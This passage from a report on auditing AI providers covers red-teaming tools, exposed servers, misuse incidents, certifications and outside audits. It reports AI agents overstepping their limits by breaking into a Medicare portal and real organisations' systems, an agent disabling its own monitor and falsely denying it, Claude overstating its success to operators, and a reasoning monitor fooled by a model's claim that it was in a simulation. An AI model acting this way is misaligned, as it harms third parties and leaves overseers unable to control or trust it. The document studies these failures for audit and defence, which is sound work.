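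*Silent Brothers*, a study by SentinelLABS and the scanning company Censys, found 175,108 exposed Ollama servers over 293 days. More than a third appeared only once, while 13% accounted for about three-quarters of the sightings. About 48% advertised that their models could use tools, which is a reason to investigate but doesn't show that anyone had connected a tool to private data.

A scan by the security company UpGuard (2025) found that in March 2025, 117 of about 400 exposed servers running llama.cpp, another program for open-weight models, had a debugging page open where anyone could read users' prompts. Fifty showed the same sample physics question and 44 showed no prompt. The company found no corporate data, but two servers displayed 952 different messages from sexual role-play chats in a single day. Some of the stories involved children, so the search for leaks also found possible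 misuse.

These scans reveal little about any particular company. An auditor can learn more by trying to reach the company's model servers from outside its network without logging in. Any reply is a fault unless the company meant that server to be public.

### Automated testing tools

Testers can send thousands of queries with free tools such as garak, PyRIT and promptfoo. *garak* (2024) describes that tool's four components: generators connect to the model, probes supply the attacks, buffs alter the prompts, and detectors evaluate the replies. Microsoft's PyRIT can use one language model to write the attacks and another to score the replies. It can also hold a conversation, changing its approach after each reply. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) describes promptfoo as running tests listed in a configuration file, using plugins to generate attacks and software to grade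 the results.

| Tool | What it checks | How it scores | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| garak | Replies to a large set of known attacks | Mostly by looking for particular text | Misses a secret in different words |
| PyRIT | Single attacks and whole conversations | A language model gives a yes or no, or a score | The scoring model misjudges a reply |
| promptfoo | Whatever the tester lists or the plugins generate | Automated grading | The tester leaves out a user, document or tool |

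If an answer gives Odile Brandt's salary as "just over sixty-one thousand", a search for "61,370" will miss it. A language model checking the answer may detect the leak, but could also flag an invented salary as one.

Brokman, Hofman and colleagues (2024), in *Insights and Current Gaps in Open-Source LLM Vulnerability Scanners*, compared the scoring of four tools, including garak and PyRIT but not promptfoo, with human labels on more than 1,000 replies. PyRIT was the most reliable. Garak's error rate in detecting successful attacks was 37% in its worst category. Garak and PyRIT have both changed since the late-2024 versions tested, so a tester should label a sample of replies by hand to find the current error rate. If a tool that misses 37% of leaks finds none in 500 queries, the upper bound on the leak rate is about 0.95% instead of 0.6%.

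The tester has to supply the accounts, canaries and permissions, because none of these tools can determine on its own that the brewery's juniors are not allowed to read the salary file. A tool connected only to the chat window would also have missed most of the 140 failures in the first run, because those appeared only in the retrieval log.

### When a result expires

A clean result applies to the system as it was on the day of the test. If the developer had relied on the system prompt to keep the two firms' data apart, a new model might follow it less reliably. A permission filter in the search doesn't depend on the model, so its test results remain useful until someone changes the filter, the index or the ownership labels. A new connector can bypass both the prompt and the filter. If the developer links the assistant to a shared calendar, the brewery's staff may be able to see the shipping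 firm's meetings without searching the index.

The change may also come from another company, since a developer that always requests a provider's latest model can get a new one without changing any code. Jarin and colleagues had to leave Meta AI and Perplexity out of their study because both products dropped long-term memory partway through. An audit report should therefore give the test date, the model and system prompt versions, the connectors, and the search and memory settings.

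Repeating all 3,000 queries after every change may cost too much, but a shorter test of 200 will almost certainly catch a change that makes 5% of forbidden queries leak. It has an 87% chance of catching a 1% leak rate but only an 18% chance of catching a rate of 0.1%. The developer could run the short test after each change and save the full one for new models, new connectors and changes to permissions.

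## What reported incidents show about detection

Incident reports describe failures that happened, which can include ones nobody thought to test for. If a report includes dates, an auditor can work out how long the problem went on before anyone noticed. Reports from 2025 and 2026 also show who tends to notice each kind of problem and which records they needed to prove it.

### Misuse of providers' accounts

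Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes a criminal who used its coding agent, Claude Code, to steal data and demand money for not publishing it. The attacks may have affected at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers and emergency services. Anthropic banned the accounts, then began building a classifier for this kind of activity, which suggests that its existing classifiers weren't designed to catch it. Anthropic didn't explain what first alerted it to the attacks. It placed them within "just the last month", but a later report dates their discovery to June, so it's unclear which month it meant.

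That later report, Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), describes how a group that Anthropic considers Chinese state-sponsored targeted about 30 organisations. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins. It detected the campaign in mid-September 2025, spent ten days tracing its extent, and banned accounts as it found them. The operators had posed as security testers, but their sustained activity eventually led to their detection. Anthropic didn't report how long the campaign had been running before it was detected.

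The espionage case also shows the limits of a conversation log as evidence. Claude often overstated its success to the operators, for example by reporting passwords that did not work, so an investigator who counted break-ins from its messages would have counted too many. The log is good evidence of what the operators attempted. Confirming a break-in requires records from the target, and Anthropic acknowledges that it can see only what happens on Claude.

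Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) described a Chinese-speaking group that had targeted roughly fifty organisations. According to Anthropic, the group took student data from an education company, got into a retailer's live systems and retrieved citizens' records from a Southeast Asian government agency. Anthropic banned the accounts but did not say when the activity began or what the first alert was. It also wrote that the operators' hands-on work was "exclusively" against victims in China, which is hard to reconcile with the retrieval of the Southeast Asian agency's records unless automated software took them.

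Two other cases in that report do include durations. Criminals used one stolen API key for about three weeks, and a lone hacktivist ran a campaign for a month entirely on stolen keys. Since a provider attributes each request to the key's owner, the owner has a good chance of noticing the extra traffic. But an owner that compares its own log with the provider's bill only once a month may well not discover a three-week theft until it has ended.

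### Leaks onto the open internet

302.ai sells access to models from several providers, including ChatGPT and Claude. Researchers at the news site Cybernews found 17.6 million of its files in cloud storage that anyone could open, according to Tech Times UK's *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files* (2026). More than 144,000 were chat logs with prompts, answers and timestamps, and some contained home addresses and dates of birth. The files went offline after the researchers contacted the company.

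The files proved that the exposure had happened, but not why it happened or who else had seen them. Cybernews thought the exposure was probably accidental and found no evidence that criminals had copied anything. That is weak reassurance, because a researcher who finds an open storage account can't see who downloaded from it earlier. The account's access log could show this, if 302.ai had turned logging on.

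Some of the logs came from the customer-support chatbot of a sex doll manufacturer, whose customers had probably never heard of 302.ai. Even if the model's provider had deleted its copy of their conversations on time, 302.ai still had one. An auditor who checked only the provider's retention period would have missed the leak.

In July 2025, Fast Company reported that a Google search could find nearly 4,500 ChatGPT conversations. Users had created public links to these conversations and ticked a box that let search engines list them. OpenAI removed the option within about a day. Whether this counts as a leak depends on whether the users understood what the box did. Nobody had bypassed a permission, so an access review would have found nothing wrong. A tester could have noticed the problem by sharing a conversation that contained a canary and searching for it a week later.

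### Agents that exceeded their authority

An AI agent can also break into a system without being asked to. The agents in the following cases were working on the companies' own tasks and tests, not for customers, but investigators had to rely on similar logs and monitors to catch them.

On 19 June 2026, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents released to parliament to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, 54 days later, after reviewing billions of past agent runs. It took another 29 days to tell Services Australia, the agency responsible, and did so by emailing an inbox for public tips. Staff checked that inbox once a day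 and read the email almost 36 hours after it arrived. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email.

On 24 September, the government made the breach public and the prime minister criticised OpenAI's response, Coker reports in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), OpenAI said it had wanted to finish investigating and give the agencies a detailed account. It accepted that it should have shared its early findings sooner.

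An auditor would check each delay differently. For the 54-day delay, the auditor would ask who routinely reads the records of agent runs. For the 29-day delay, the auditor would look for a deadline in OpenAI's notification procedure, and for the 36-hour delay, the auditor would send a test message to the agency's inbox. OpenAI also said in its email that its review had found no evidence that the agent had accessed personal information. The obvious way to check that finding independently would be to examine the portal's server logs.

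Besides the Medicare breach, OpenAI was late to discover other incidents. In September, the company published six cases, the first under a new disclosure framework (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). It published four more in October. OpenAI rated two new incidents "critical" but didn't discover or disclose them until months after they happened (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*).

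Anthropic discovered break-ins by its own models after a disclosure by OpenAI prompted it to look. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI announced that its models had escaped a test environment and reached the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and data. Two days later, Anthropic began searching 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs, according to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). By 24 July it had found three incidents, the earliest from April, in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems. In the most serious, Claude obtained login details and access to several hundred rows of live data. Anthropic notified the organisations on 27 July and published its account on 30 July. The two organisations it had reached by then had not noticed anything.

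The search had missed a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic found it in August while gathering transcripts for METR, an evaluation organisation that was to investigate independently. Anthropic disclosed the incident on 9 September but gave few details, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Discloses Fourth AI Hacking Incident Involving Claude Opus 4.6* (2026).

Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts. A first pass looked for signs of internet access and picked out 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed. The scan found all four known incidents again and no others as serious. This result is not conclusive, because a scan that misses half of all incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time. The 95% upper bound on the miss rate is about 53%. That bound assumes that the four incidents are typical, and Anthropic already knew what they looked like when it ran the scan.

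Anthropic also tested its newer monitors on the old incidents. The ones that block dangerous actions as they happen reliably caught these behaviours. Another type, which reads a model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed one incident because Claude Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation and the monitor accepted this. A monitor that relies on the model's own explanation can therefore repeat the model's mistake.

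On 3 October, an OpenAI agent switched off security alerts while fixing a testing system. Three days later, another agent removed its own monitor and told the programmer that it hadn't. OpenAI disclosed both cases on 20 October and said it had no satisfying explanation, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026). OpenAI had also seen several other agents launch software with monitoring switched off. A monitor that reports nothing may be off, which an auditor can check by comparing the list of agents that ran on a given day with those in the monitor's records.

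### Who noticed first

The table also includes a case that an outside tester reported. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access for a test, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions online.

| Case | Who found it first | How long it took | Evidence | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
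| Data extortion, at least 17 possible victims | Anthropic | About two months from finding to report | Claude Code activity | What raised the first alert |
| Espionage, about 30 targets | Anthropic | About two months from detection to report | Claude Code activity | When the campaign began |
| Attacks on about 50 organisations | Anthropic | Not stated | Claude activity | Start date and first alert |
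| 302.ai's open storage | Cybernews | Length of exposure not established | The exposed files | Whether anyone else copied them |
| Shared ChatGPT conversations | Fast Company | Option removed about a day after the report | Google results | How many users understood the setting |
| Medicare portal | OpenAI | Up to 54 days to find, 29 more to notify | Records of agent runs | Independent check on what the agent read |
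| Agents weakening monitoring | OpenAI | 14 and 17 days to disclose | OpenAI's account of internal coding jobs | Why the agents did it |
| Anthropic's first three incidents | Anthropic | Over three months for the earliest, then six days to publish | Test transcripts | Why Mythos 5 discounted signs that its target was real |
| Anthropic's fourth incident | Anthropic | About seven months | Transcripts missed by the first search | What happened to the victims |
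| Mythos 5 in an outside test | UK AI Security Institute | Reported 4 August 2026 | The institute's own test | Anthropic's assessment, still to come in September |

Outsiders found three of the ten incidents first, including both leaks, mostly because outsiders and providers can see different things. Anyone can come across an open storage account or a Google result, but only the provider can read across its users' accounts. The extortion victims, for instance, knew they had been attacked but would have had no obvious way to tell that the attacker was using Claude. Leaks that stay behind a login, such as an employee reading a customer's chats, are hard for outsiders to find, so they may be missing from the table.

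The unintended recipient of leaked data may also detect the leak. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* describes Anthropic's allegation that the Chinese labs Moonshot and DeepSeek silently forwarded their customers' requests to Claude and passed off its answers as their own. If the allegation is true, those customers' data reached Anthropic without their agreement, and Anthropic found the leak while investigating misuse.

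Even when a company found the problem itself, it often looked only after something else prompted it. OpenAI found the Medicare breach in a review that followed the Hugging Face incident, which also led to Anthropic's first search. Preparing files for METR turned up the fourth case. The transcripts had existed for weeks or months before anyone read them for this purpose. Anthropic could find a January incident in August only because it still had the transcript. If a customer's API traffic had contained something similar, the routine copy would have been gone after 30 days.

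### Why published cases cannot be counted

A misuse case becomes public only if someone detects it and then decides to disclose it. The number of published cases is therefore the number of operations multiplied by the share detected and the share of those disclosed. Here are two invented providers:

| | Provider A | Provider B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful operations in a year | 1,000 | 200 |
| Share detected | 10% | 50% |
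| Share of detected cases published | 10% | 20% |
| Published cases | 10 | 20 |

Provider B appears to have twice as much misuse as Provider A, although it has a fifth as much and is much better at finding it. Ranking providers by published cases would reward A for its weaker detection. Comparisons of one provider's counts over time, such as Anthropic's totals of banned accounts, have the same problem.

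Published cases also tend to be unusual ones. Anthropic wrote that its September 2026 cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel activity it had identified. They are useful for learning what attackers are capable of, but much less useful for learning about typical attacker behaviour.

A larger sample doesn't remove the bias that comes from studying only the offenders a provider caught. In another analysis, Anthropic studied 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber-related violations between March 2025 and March 2026, so the sample leaves out any offenders it missed. Suppose half of all offenders are skilled, and the provider catches 20% of the skilled ones and 80% of the rest. Only a fifth of the banned accounts will belong to skilled offenders, and studying ten times as many would still put the skilled share at about a fifth instead of half.

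Published detection delays are also biased, and probably understate the true average, because they exclude incidents that nobody has found yet. Anthropic's January incident went unnoticed for seven months, and that delay became public only because the company happened to look again.

Anthropic also reported finding no malicious activity on its Fable and Mythos models in the September cases, apart from one case of distillation. Stronger safeguards may have prevented misuse of those models, and the compulsory 30-day retention of their traffic should have made misuse easier to find from June onwards. But attackers on those models may also have been better at hiding, and a selection of notable cases can't show which explanation is right.

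A single case can still disprove a claim. If a provider states that it blocks stolen keys within a day, one stolen key that worked for three weeks shows that the control failed at least once.

### What outsiders can check

The National (2026) quoted an X user who complained that Anthropic keeps making claims that "cannot be verified" and that the media repeat without question. Martin (2026), in *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations*, reported that security experts largely applauded the September report, but pointed out that Anthropic gave no figures for the overall scale of misuse. Martin also found the report more useful than OpenAI's similar ones because it analysed several campaigns in depth and included indicators of compromise. These are technical traces, such as internet addresses, that other organisations can look for in their own logs.

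If a ministry finds one of the listed addresses in its logs, it has evidence independent of Anthropic that it was in contact with the attackers' equipment. It still has to take Anthropic's word that the attackers used Claude. Outside evidence is similarly limited for the Russian campaign against hotel Wi-Fi in that report. Microsoft had published its own account of the technique in July, which supports the claim that the attacks took place but not the details of what Claude did.

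Anthropic's earlier reports gave outsiders less information. The August 2025 report illustrated the extortion case with "simulated" ransom notes and instructions instead of the originals, and Anthropic shared the technical indicators only with partners. The November 2025 espionage report contained no indicators and no evidence for attributing the campaign to the Chinese state. Press coverage that relies on a company's own statement doesn't fill such gaps. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) and the Korea Times article both relay OpenAI's account of the October cases, so they count as one source.

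Anthropic said in July 2026 that it couldn't release most of its incident transcripts because it had to protect the affected organisations, although it published one with light redactions. It also described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, because the models appeared to believe they were in a simulation. In September it withdrew that explanation, writing that it shouldn't have made such strong claims based on what Claude said it believed, and blamed its wish to disclose quickly. OpenAI waited until it had more to report about Medicare, and the delay angered the Australian government. A company can avoid both late notification and premature conclusions by notifying victims at once and labelling its first explanation as provisional.

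Criticism can also make companies less willing to publish what they find. David Agranovich, who founded Meta's threat-disruption team and now works at Google, warned that some coverage would blame Claude without mentioning that the public knew about the cases only because Anthropic had investigated them. "If we don't incentivize (or require) companies to share this stuff, they'll stop," he wrote, according to Martin.

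Providers have good reason to leave out names and transcripts to protect victims, but they rarely need to leave out dates. A provider could publish when the misuse began, when the first alert came, when it banned the account and when it told the victims, without identifying anyone. Naming the signal that raised the alert is riskier, because attackers could learn to avoid it. An auditor with access to the case files could check the signal as well as the dates, and could draw a random sample from every investigation the provider opened in a year, published or not. The sample would avoid the bias from selective publication, but it would still contain only misuse that someone had noticed.

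## Internal teams, certificates and outside auditors

The people with the easiest access to a provider's case files are its own employees, and many of them also run the controls that an audit would examine.

### Who does the work inside a provider

Team names and boundaries differ between companies, but a large provider needs people for at least five kinds of work.

| Team | Its work | What it shouldn't judge alone |
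|---|---|---|
| Trust and safety | Writes usage rules, runs classifiers, bans accounts, handles appeals | How much misuse its classifiers miss |
| Threat intelligence | Investigates organised misuse and links accounts | Whether it found all of an attacker's accounts |
| Security | Manages logins, protects stored data, responds to break-ins | Whether its own engineers had good reason to open conversations |
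| Privacy | Sets rules for keeping and reading data, handles deletion requests | Whether those rules match what the company promised |
| Internal audit | Tests the other teams' controls | Any control it helped to design |

The first four teams usually report to executives who also want products to launch on time. Professional standards call for internal auditors to report to the board, so that an executive can't quietly drop a bad finding. An outside auditor can test this by finding out who learned of the last failed control and whether any of them could have kept it from the board.

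The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework describes how the company makes decisions about the most severe risks, such as help with biological weapons. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the safeguards and makes a recommendation, the chief executive or a delegate decides, and a board committee can review the decision. This process doesn't establish who checks ordinary fraud detection or staff access to conversations.

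Brundage and colleagues describe how safety teams can come under pressure to narrow a test or approve a product early to meet a launch date. Even without such pressure, people tend to test for failures they already have in mind. Anthropic admitted that its pre-release checks hadn't revealed the behaviour behind its models' break-ins. It had never tried a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of a simulation with signs of the real internet and that couldn't be solved within the permitted systems.

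Outsiders can find such gaps quickly. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, lists two exercises in its *Updates*. In March 2026, one of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems for AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. In October, a METR employee and a colleague from Redwood Research reported a similar result after three weeks at OpenAI. These systems monitor the companies' own agents, not their customers, but a team that builds a fraud classifier can miss the same kinds of flaws in its own work.

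The self-audits that Shieh and Monroe-White reviewed have a related weakness, because the companies chose what to measure. Five of the ten came from Anthropic, two each from Google and Meta, and one from OpenAI. Of the 23 evaluations, 14 used public benchmarks. One company deliberately left "harmful" undefined and let its testers decide what it meant. If an audit of misuse detection similarly let each tester decide what counts as fraud, a catch rate of 95% wouldn't show how well the provider enforces its own rule against fraud.

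### What a customer can check

Business contracts often give the customer a right to audit the provider, but many let the provider first offer a certificate or an existing audit report. A visit by the customer's own auditor may require long notice and exclude anything that involves other customers. The insurer would get more from a narrow right that it can use every year. For example, the contract could require the provider to list every time an employee opened the insurer's conversations, with the number and date of the flag or request that led to it. The insurer could then match each access to the reason for it, which it can't do with Anthropic's activity feed alone.

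A questionnaire collects only the provider's own answers, so the wording matters. Any provider can answer yes to "Do you restrict access to customer data?" A better question is how many of the insurer's conversations the provider's staff opened in the past six months, and how many of those had not been flagged beforehand. The insurer can compare the answer with the feed. The insurer's own logs are even better evidence, because the provider didn't write them.

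Customers that opt out of content logging take over some of the provider's work of monitoring for misuse. For example, an insurer that runs a claims assistant under a zero-data-retention agreement needs its own logs, someone to review them and the authority to block a policyholder. If the team that built the assistant also reviews its alerts, the insurer has the same conflict of interest as the provider.

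Anthropic doesn't charge for Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, but a customer that keeps the monitoring data in its own cloud account pays the cloud company for storage, reads, writes and transfers. An administrator who deletes records early to save money could leave the monitoring system with too little data to compare. An auditor should therefore check the storage settings as well as the list of people assigned to the alerts.

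### What SOC 2 and ISO certificates cover

A SOC 2 report contains an accounting firm's opinion on a service company's controls. It must cover security, and the company chooses whether to include availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. As with SOC 1, a Type 1 report covers the design of the controls at one date, and a Type 2 report also covers how they operated over a period.

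A SOC 2 audit produces a detailed report, though people often call it a certificate. Companies usually share the report only under a confidentiality agreement. A Type 2 report lists each control, the auditor's test and any exceptions. The auditor's opinion can be favourable despite exceptions. The report also lists controls that customers must operate themselves, such as closing the accounts of employees who leave, and may exclude suppliers such as the cloud company.

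The size of each test matters too. Suppose the SOC 2 auditor drew 25 of the 2,400 readings in the earlier access review and found a good reason for all 25. At 95% confidence, as many as 11% of the readings, or roughly 270, could still be unjustified. A customer who sees only "no exceptions noted" may take this for much stronger evidence than it is.

ISO 27001 is a standard for managing information security. To be certified, a company has to show an outside certification body that it identifies its security risks, chooses controls for them, checks those controls and corrects failures. ISO 27701 covers managing personal data. ISO 42001 applies the same approach to AI, so the company has to assess the risks and effects of its AI systems and assign responsibility for them. None of these standards sets a maximum leak rate or a minimum share of misuse that a company must catch.

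OpenAI's *Security & privacy* page lists a SOC 2 Type 2 examination of the API and ChatGPT's business products. The examination covers every SOC 2 category except processing integrity. The ISO 27001 and 27701 certificates cover the API, ChatGPT Enterprise and ChatGPT Edu. The ISO 42001 certificate has the widest scope, which includes OpenAI's models and consumer products.

| Claim about misuse or leakage | Closest listed evidence | How far it supports the claim |
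|---|---|---|
| Staff need a recorded reason to open API conversations | SOC 2 Type 2 | Well, if the report lists that control and a test of it |
| OpenAI deletes routine API logs within 30 days | SOC 2 Type 2 | Well, if the test included every system that holds copies |
| Contractors see only anonymised consumer chats | ISO 42001 | Shows a process for managing risks, not that the anonymising works |
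| The monitor catches 80.6% of high-risk cybersecurity test cases | ISO 42001 | Doesn't establish the rate |
| The model won't reproduce private training text | ISO 42001 | Doesn't replace an extraction test |
| The insurer's assistant keeps policyholders' files apart | None | The insurer built the assistant and has to test it |

OpenAI has a heading for ISO 27017 and 27018, two standards for cloud services, but the description below it mentions only 27001 and 27701. OpenAI also writes that the Cloud Security Alliance's STAR registry has "evaluated" its products, but the badge on the same page reads "Self-Assessment". At STAR's first level, a company fills in the alliance's questionnaire about itself. OpenAI's compliance with PCI-DSS, the payment card industry's security standard, covers the parts of ChatGPT that support payments, and may not cover a card number that a user pastes into an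 ordinary chat. The insurer should ask for the certificates themselves, check the products and dates, and find out which controls the certification body examined.

### Proposals for outside audits

These certificates don't cover misuse error rates or leak tests, so an outside auditor would have to examine them separately. Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) in January 2026 to promote such audits. In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage describes it as a think tank working out how to make these audits effective and universal. It raised $7.5 million, partly from employees of AI companies, according to The Decoder. AVERI hopes that business customers and insurers will push providers to accept audits without a legal requirement.

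Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels. Level 1 corresponds to the best current practice, and they recommend it as the starting point for all frontier AI. They want the leading companies to reach level 2 soon. At that level, auditors see more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and examine the whole organisation. At level 4, an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company, but levels 3 and 4 aren't yet feasible.

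A provider might claim that its staff read conversations only after they have been flagged. A low-level audit might check an access log the provider supplied. A more demanding one would also establish how the provider produces the log, interview engineers and look for other routes to the data. To rule out deception, the auditor would have to show that the provider hadn't built a secret route and hidden it from everyone the auditor met.

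Brundage and colleagues found that, as of December 2025, most outside evaluators had the same access as ordinary users. Assessments covered a single point in time, were done under confidential contracts, and focused on models. Few examined safeguards or controls across a whole platform, though these include most of the protections against misuse and leakage.

They also want accreditation for auditors, disclosure of financial ties, and waiting periods before people move between audit jobs and AI companies. A separate body, modelled on the PCAOB, would audit the auditors. They cite Enron and Wirecard as warnings about auditors who depend on a few large clients. AI auditing is especially vulnerable to this because so few companies develop the most advanced models.

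### The dispute over access

With only API access, an auditor can simulate fraud to see whether the provider bans the account, or try to extract training text from the model. But the auditor can't see who opened a stored conversation, whether the provider deleted it, or what misuse by real users the classifiers missed, so supporters of deeper access argue that API access alone can't justify strong assurances.

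Providers have reasons to refuse outside auditors access. Letting an auditor read conversations exposes them to another stranger, and some customers don't allow even the provider's staff to read them. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) adds that some information could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, such as details of computing power and training.

Auditors can also be hacked. METR (2026) reported that attackers stole one of its API keys in March and used up a large amount of credit. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through an address it had exposed by accident. METR believes they got no sensitive information in either case, but it called both incidents near misses and spent more on security afterwards. It also limits what its own staff know, using six levels of confidentiality (METR, 2026). At the strictest level,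 only the researchers working on an unreleased model know about it, and they use a codename for it.

An auditor can reduce these risks by starting with records that contain no conversation text. Times, account names and ID numbers are enough to match 2,400 readings to earlier flags. To measure a classifier's catch rate, the auditor can bring new test cases and watch the provider run them, without seeing how the classifier works. The auditor needs real conversations to judge whether the classifier's flags were correct, but could read a sample in the provider's office and take away only the counts.

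Brundage and colleagues suggest similar arrangements, such as showing the most sensitive material to a few auditors on site under a strict confidentiality agreement. They also propose having AI summarise material that nobody outside the company may read. The auditor would have to test the summaries, for instance by planting a few known violations in the records and checking that the AI reports them. Summaries can also leak private details, as the attack on Clio showed.

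### METR's work inside Anthropic

Anthropic has given METR more than API access. In October, it gave six METR researchers company laptops, office space and internal tools roughly equivalent to those of its own risk assessment teams. It encouraged employees to share information with them as they would with colleagues. According to *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), Anthropic can't veto publication but can require redactions in narrow categories agreed beforehand, including customer data, legally privileged material and model architectures. METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified.

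Two of METR's recent reviews show how much the terms of a review can matter. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under older terms that let Anthropic veto the review or redact any part of it, but Anthropic redacted nothing. METR's researchers had far more access for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative.

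| | October review | November assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Anthropic's account of misalignment risk | How much AI speeds up Anthropic's research |
| What METR used | Anthropic's internal risk report | Extensive non-public data |
| Anthropic's rights | Veto publication or redact any part | Redact any non-public information |
| What Anthropic removed | Nothing | Most of the most informative evidence |

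The October review was based on a single report, so it contained much less that Anthropic might want to remove. The number of redactions is therefore a poor measure of a company's openness. In November, METR could at least publish its main conclusions about risk and describe what was missing. Readers still have to trust its judgement of evidence they can't see, and METR wrote that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

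In November, Anthropic had the right to redact "any non-public information", which also looks broader than the narrow categories it had announced three weeks earlier. Anthropic and METR may have agreed on the terms of that assessment before the announcement. An auditor relying on METR's work should check which terms applied to each report.

The access still left METR free to disagree. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Outside review can also change what a company publishes. In May, METR (2026) posted its original and updated reviews of an earlier risk report, and expected Anthropic to revise the public version of that report in line with the updated review.

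The METR review most relevant to the reported incidents is not yet available. On 31 August, Anthropic was planning to have METR examine the break-ins by its models, and by 9 September it had signed an agreement. The agreement covers all four incidents and lets METR read transcripts from outside the periods when the incidents occurred. Anthropic employees may share confidential information with METR. The first term is eight weeks, and the two organizations can extend it.

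On 5 December, METR's home page listed a brief investigation of the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident, but no report on Anthropic's incidents. If the eight weeks began on 9 September, they ended on 4 November. The delay doesn't show that anything went wrong, because Anthropic promised METR as much time as it needed, and METR expects a full investigation of this kind to take weeks or months, according to The Decoder.

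METR wants investigators to be able to run the models involved and reproduce their behaviour, as well as read complete transcripts and interview staff. Anthropic's description of the agreement mentions transcripts and staff, but not running the models. Without running them, METR could check what Anthropic found in its records, but would have difficulty checking Anthropic's experiments on why the models acted as they did.

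None of this work tests how well Anthropic detects misuse by customers or controls staff access to customers' conversations. METR's access could make such checks possible, but a customer can't cite METR's reports as evidence that Anthropic deletes the customer's prompts on time.

### Whether the auditors are independent

Anthropic compares METR's researchers to the examiners that bank regulators place inside large banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison because a bank can't send its examiners home, while Anthropic can withdraw METR's access. Gyges also thinks METR has too few staff and is too close to the company. METR has disclosed that it works in a research centre that also hosts some employees of AI companies, and that some of its staff have strong social ties to such employees, which might require an accountant to step aside from an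 audit.

METR has acknowledged that its need for good relations with companies affects its work. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot in which METR offered companies a "silent exit option", apparently a way to withdraw without an announcement. The published report also omits some supporting details that companies had redacted, and it does not note each omission. METR depends less on the companies for money than an accounting firm does on its clients, since it raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August. But it relies on them for access, and they have given it free use of their models.

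The argument is also political. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports attacks on some evaluators for their ties to effective altruism, a movement in which many people worry about catastrophic risks from AI. Anthropic judges evaluators' independence by whether they hold equity in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. This test covers financial ties better than friendships or shared beliefs. Using several auditors would help if they don't all share the same ties. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture.

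Independence and access don't guarantee a good audit. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, argues that expertise and repeatable tests matter too (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). Cotra thinks it is too early to talk about auditing the risk of losing control of AI, because companies rarely make standardised claims that anyone could verify (*Evidence about risk should be transparent*, 2026).

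That objection is weaker for data leakage, where providers already make testable claims about deletion and staff access. Claims about misuse are often much vaguer. Before an auditor can check that a provider "detects serious misuse", the provider has to define serious misuse, state what share it expects to catch, and say how many harmless users it is willing to flag by mistake.

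## What regulators and courts can demand

METR can read Anthropic's transcripts because Anthropic agreed. A regulator or court can demand records without the company's agreement, but each has power only over particular companies for particular purposes, and some of the newest powers don't apply yet.

### Logs from high-risk systems in the EU

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, sets logging rules for systems it classes as high-risk. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their life, so that people can identify risks and monitor how the systems are working. Article 19 requires the company that puts a system on the market to keep the logs it controls for at least six months, and Article 26 requires the same of the organisation using the system. National authorities can demand these logs.

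Most chatbots fall outside these rules. The list of high-risk uses in the Act's Annex III includes sorting job applications and pricing life or health insurance, but not answering questions about water damage claims. The insurer could therefore log nothing from its claims assistant without breaking these three articles. Even for high-risk systems, the Act leaves the content of the log largely open. It lists minimum fields only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd, so a log might comply without recording which documents the system retrieved.

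None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for Annex III uses, but an amendment postponed them. European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) announced Parliament's approval on 16 June, and EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported the Council's on 29 June. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have EU safety rules, according to the timeline in European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026.

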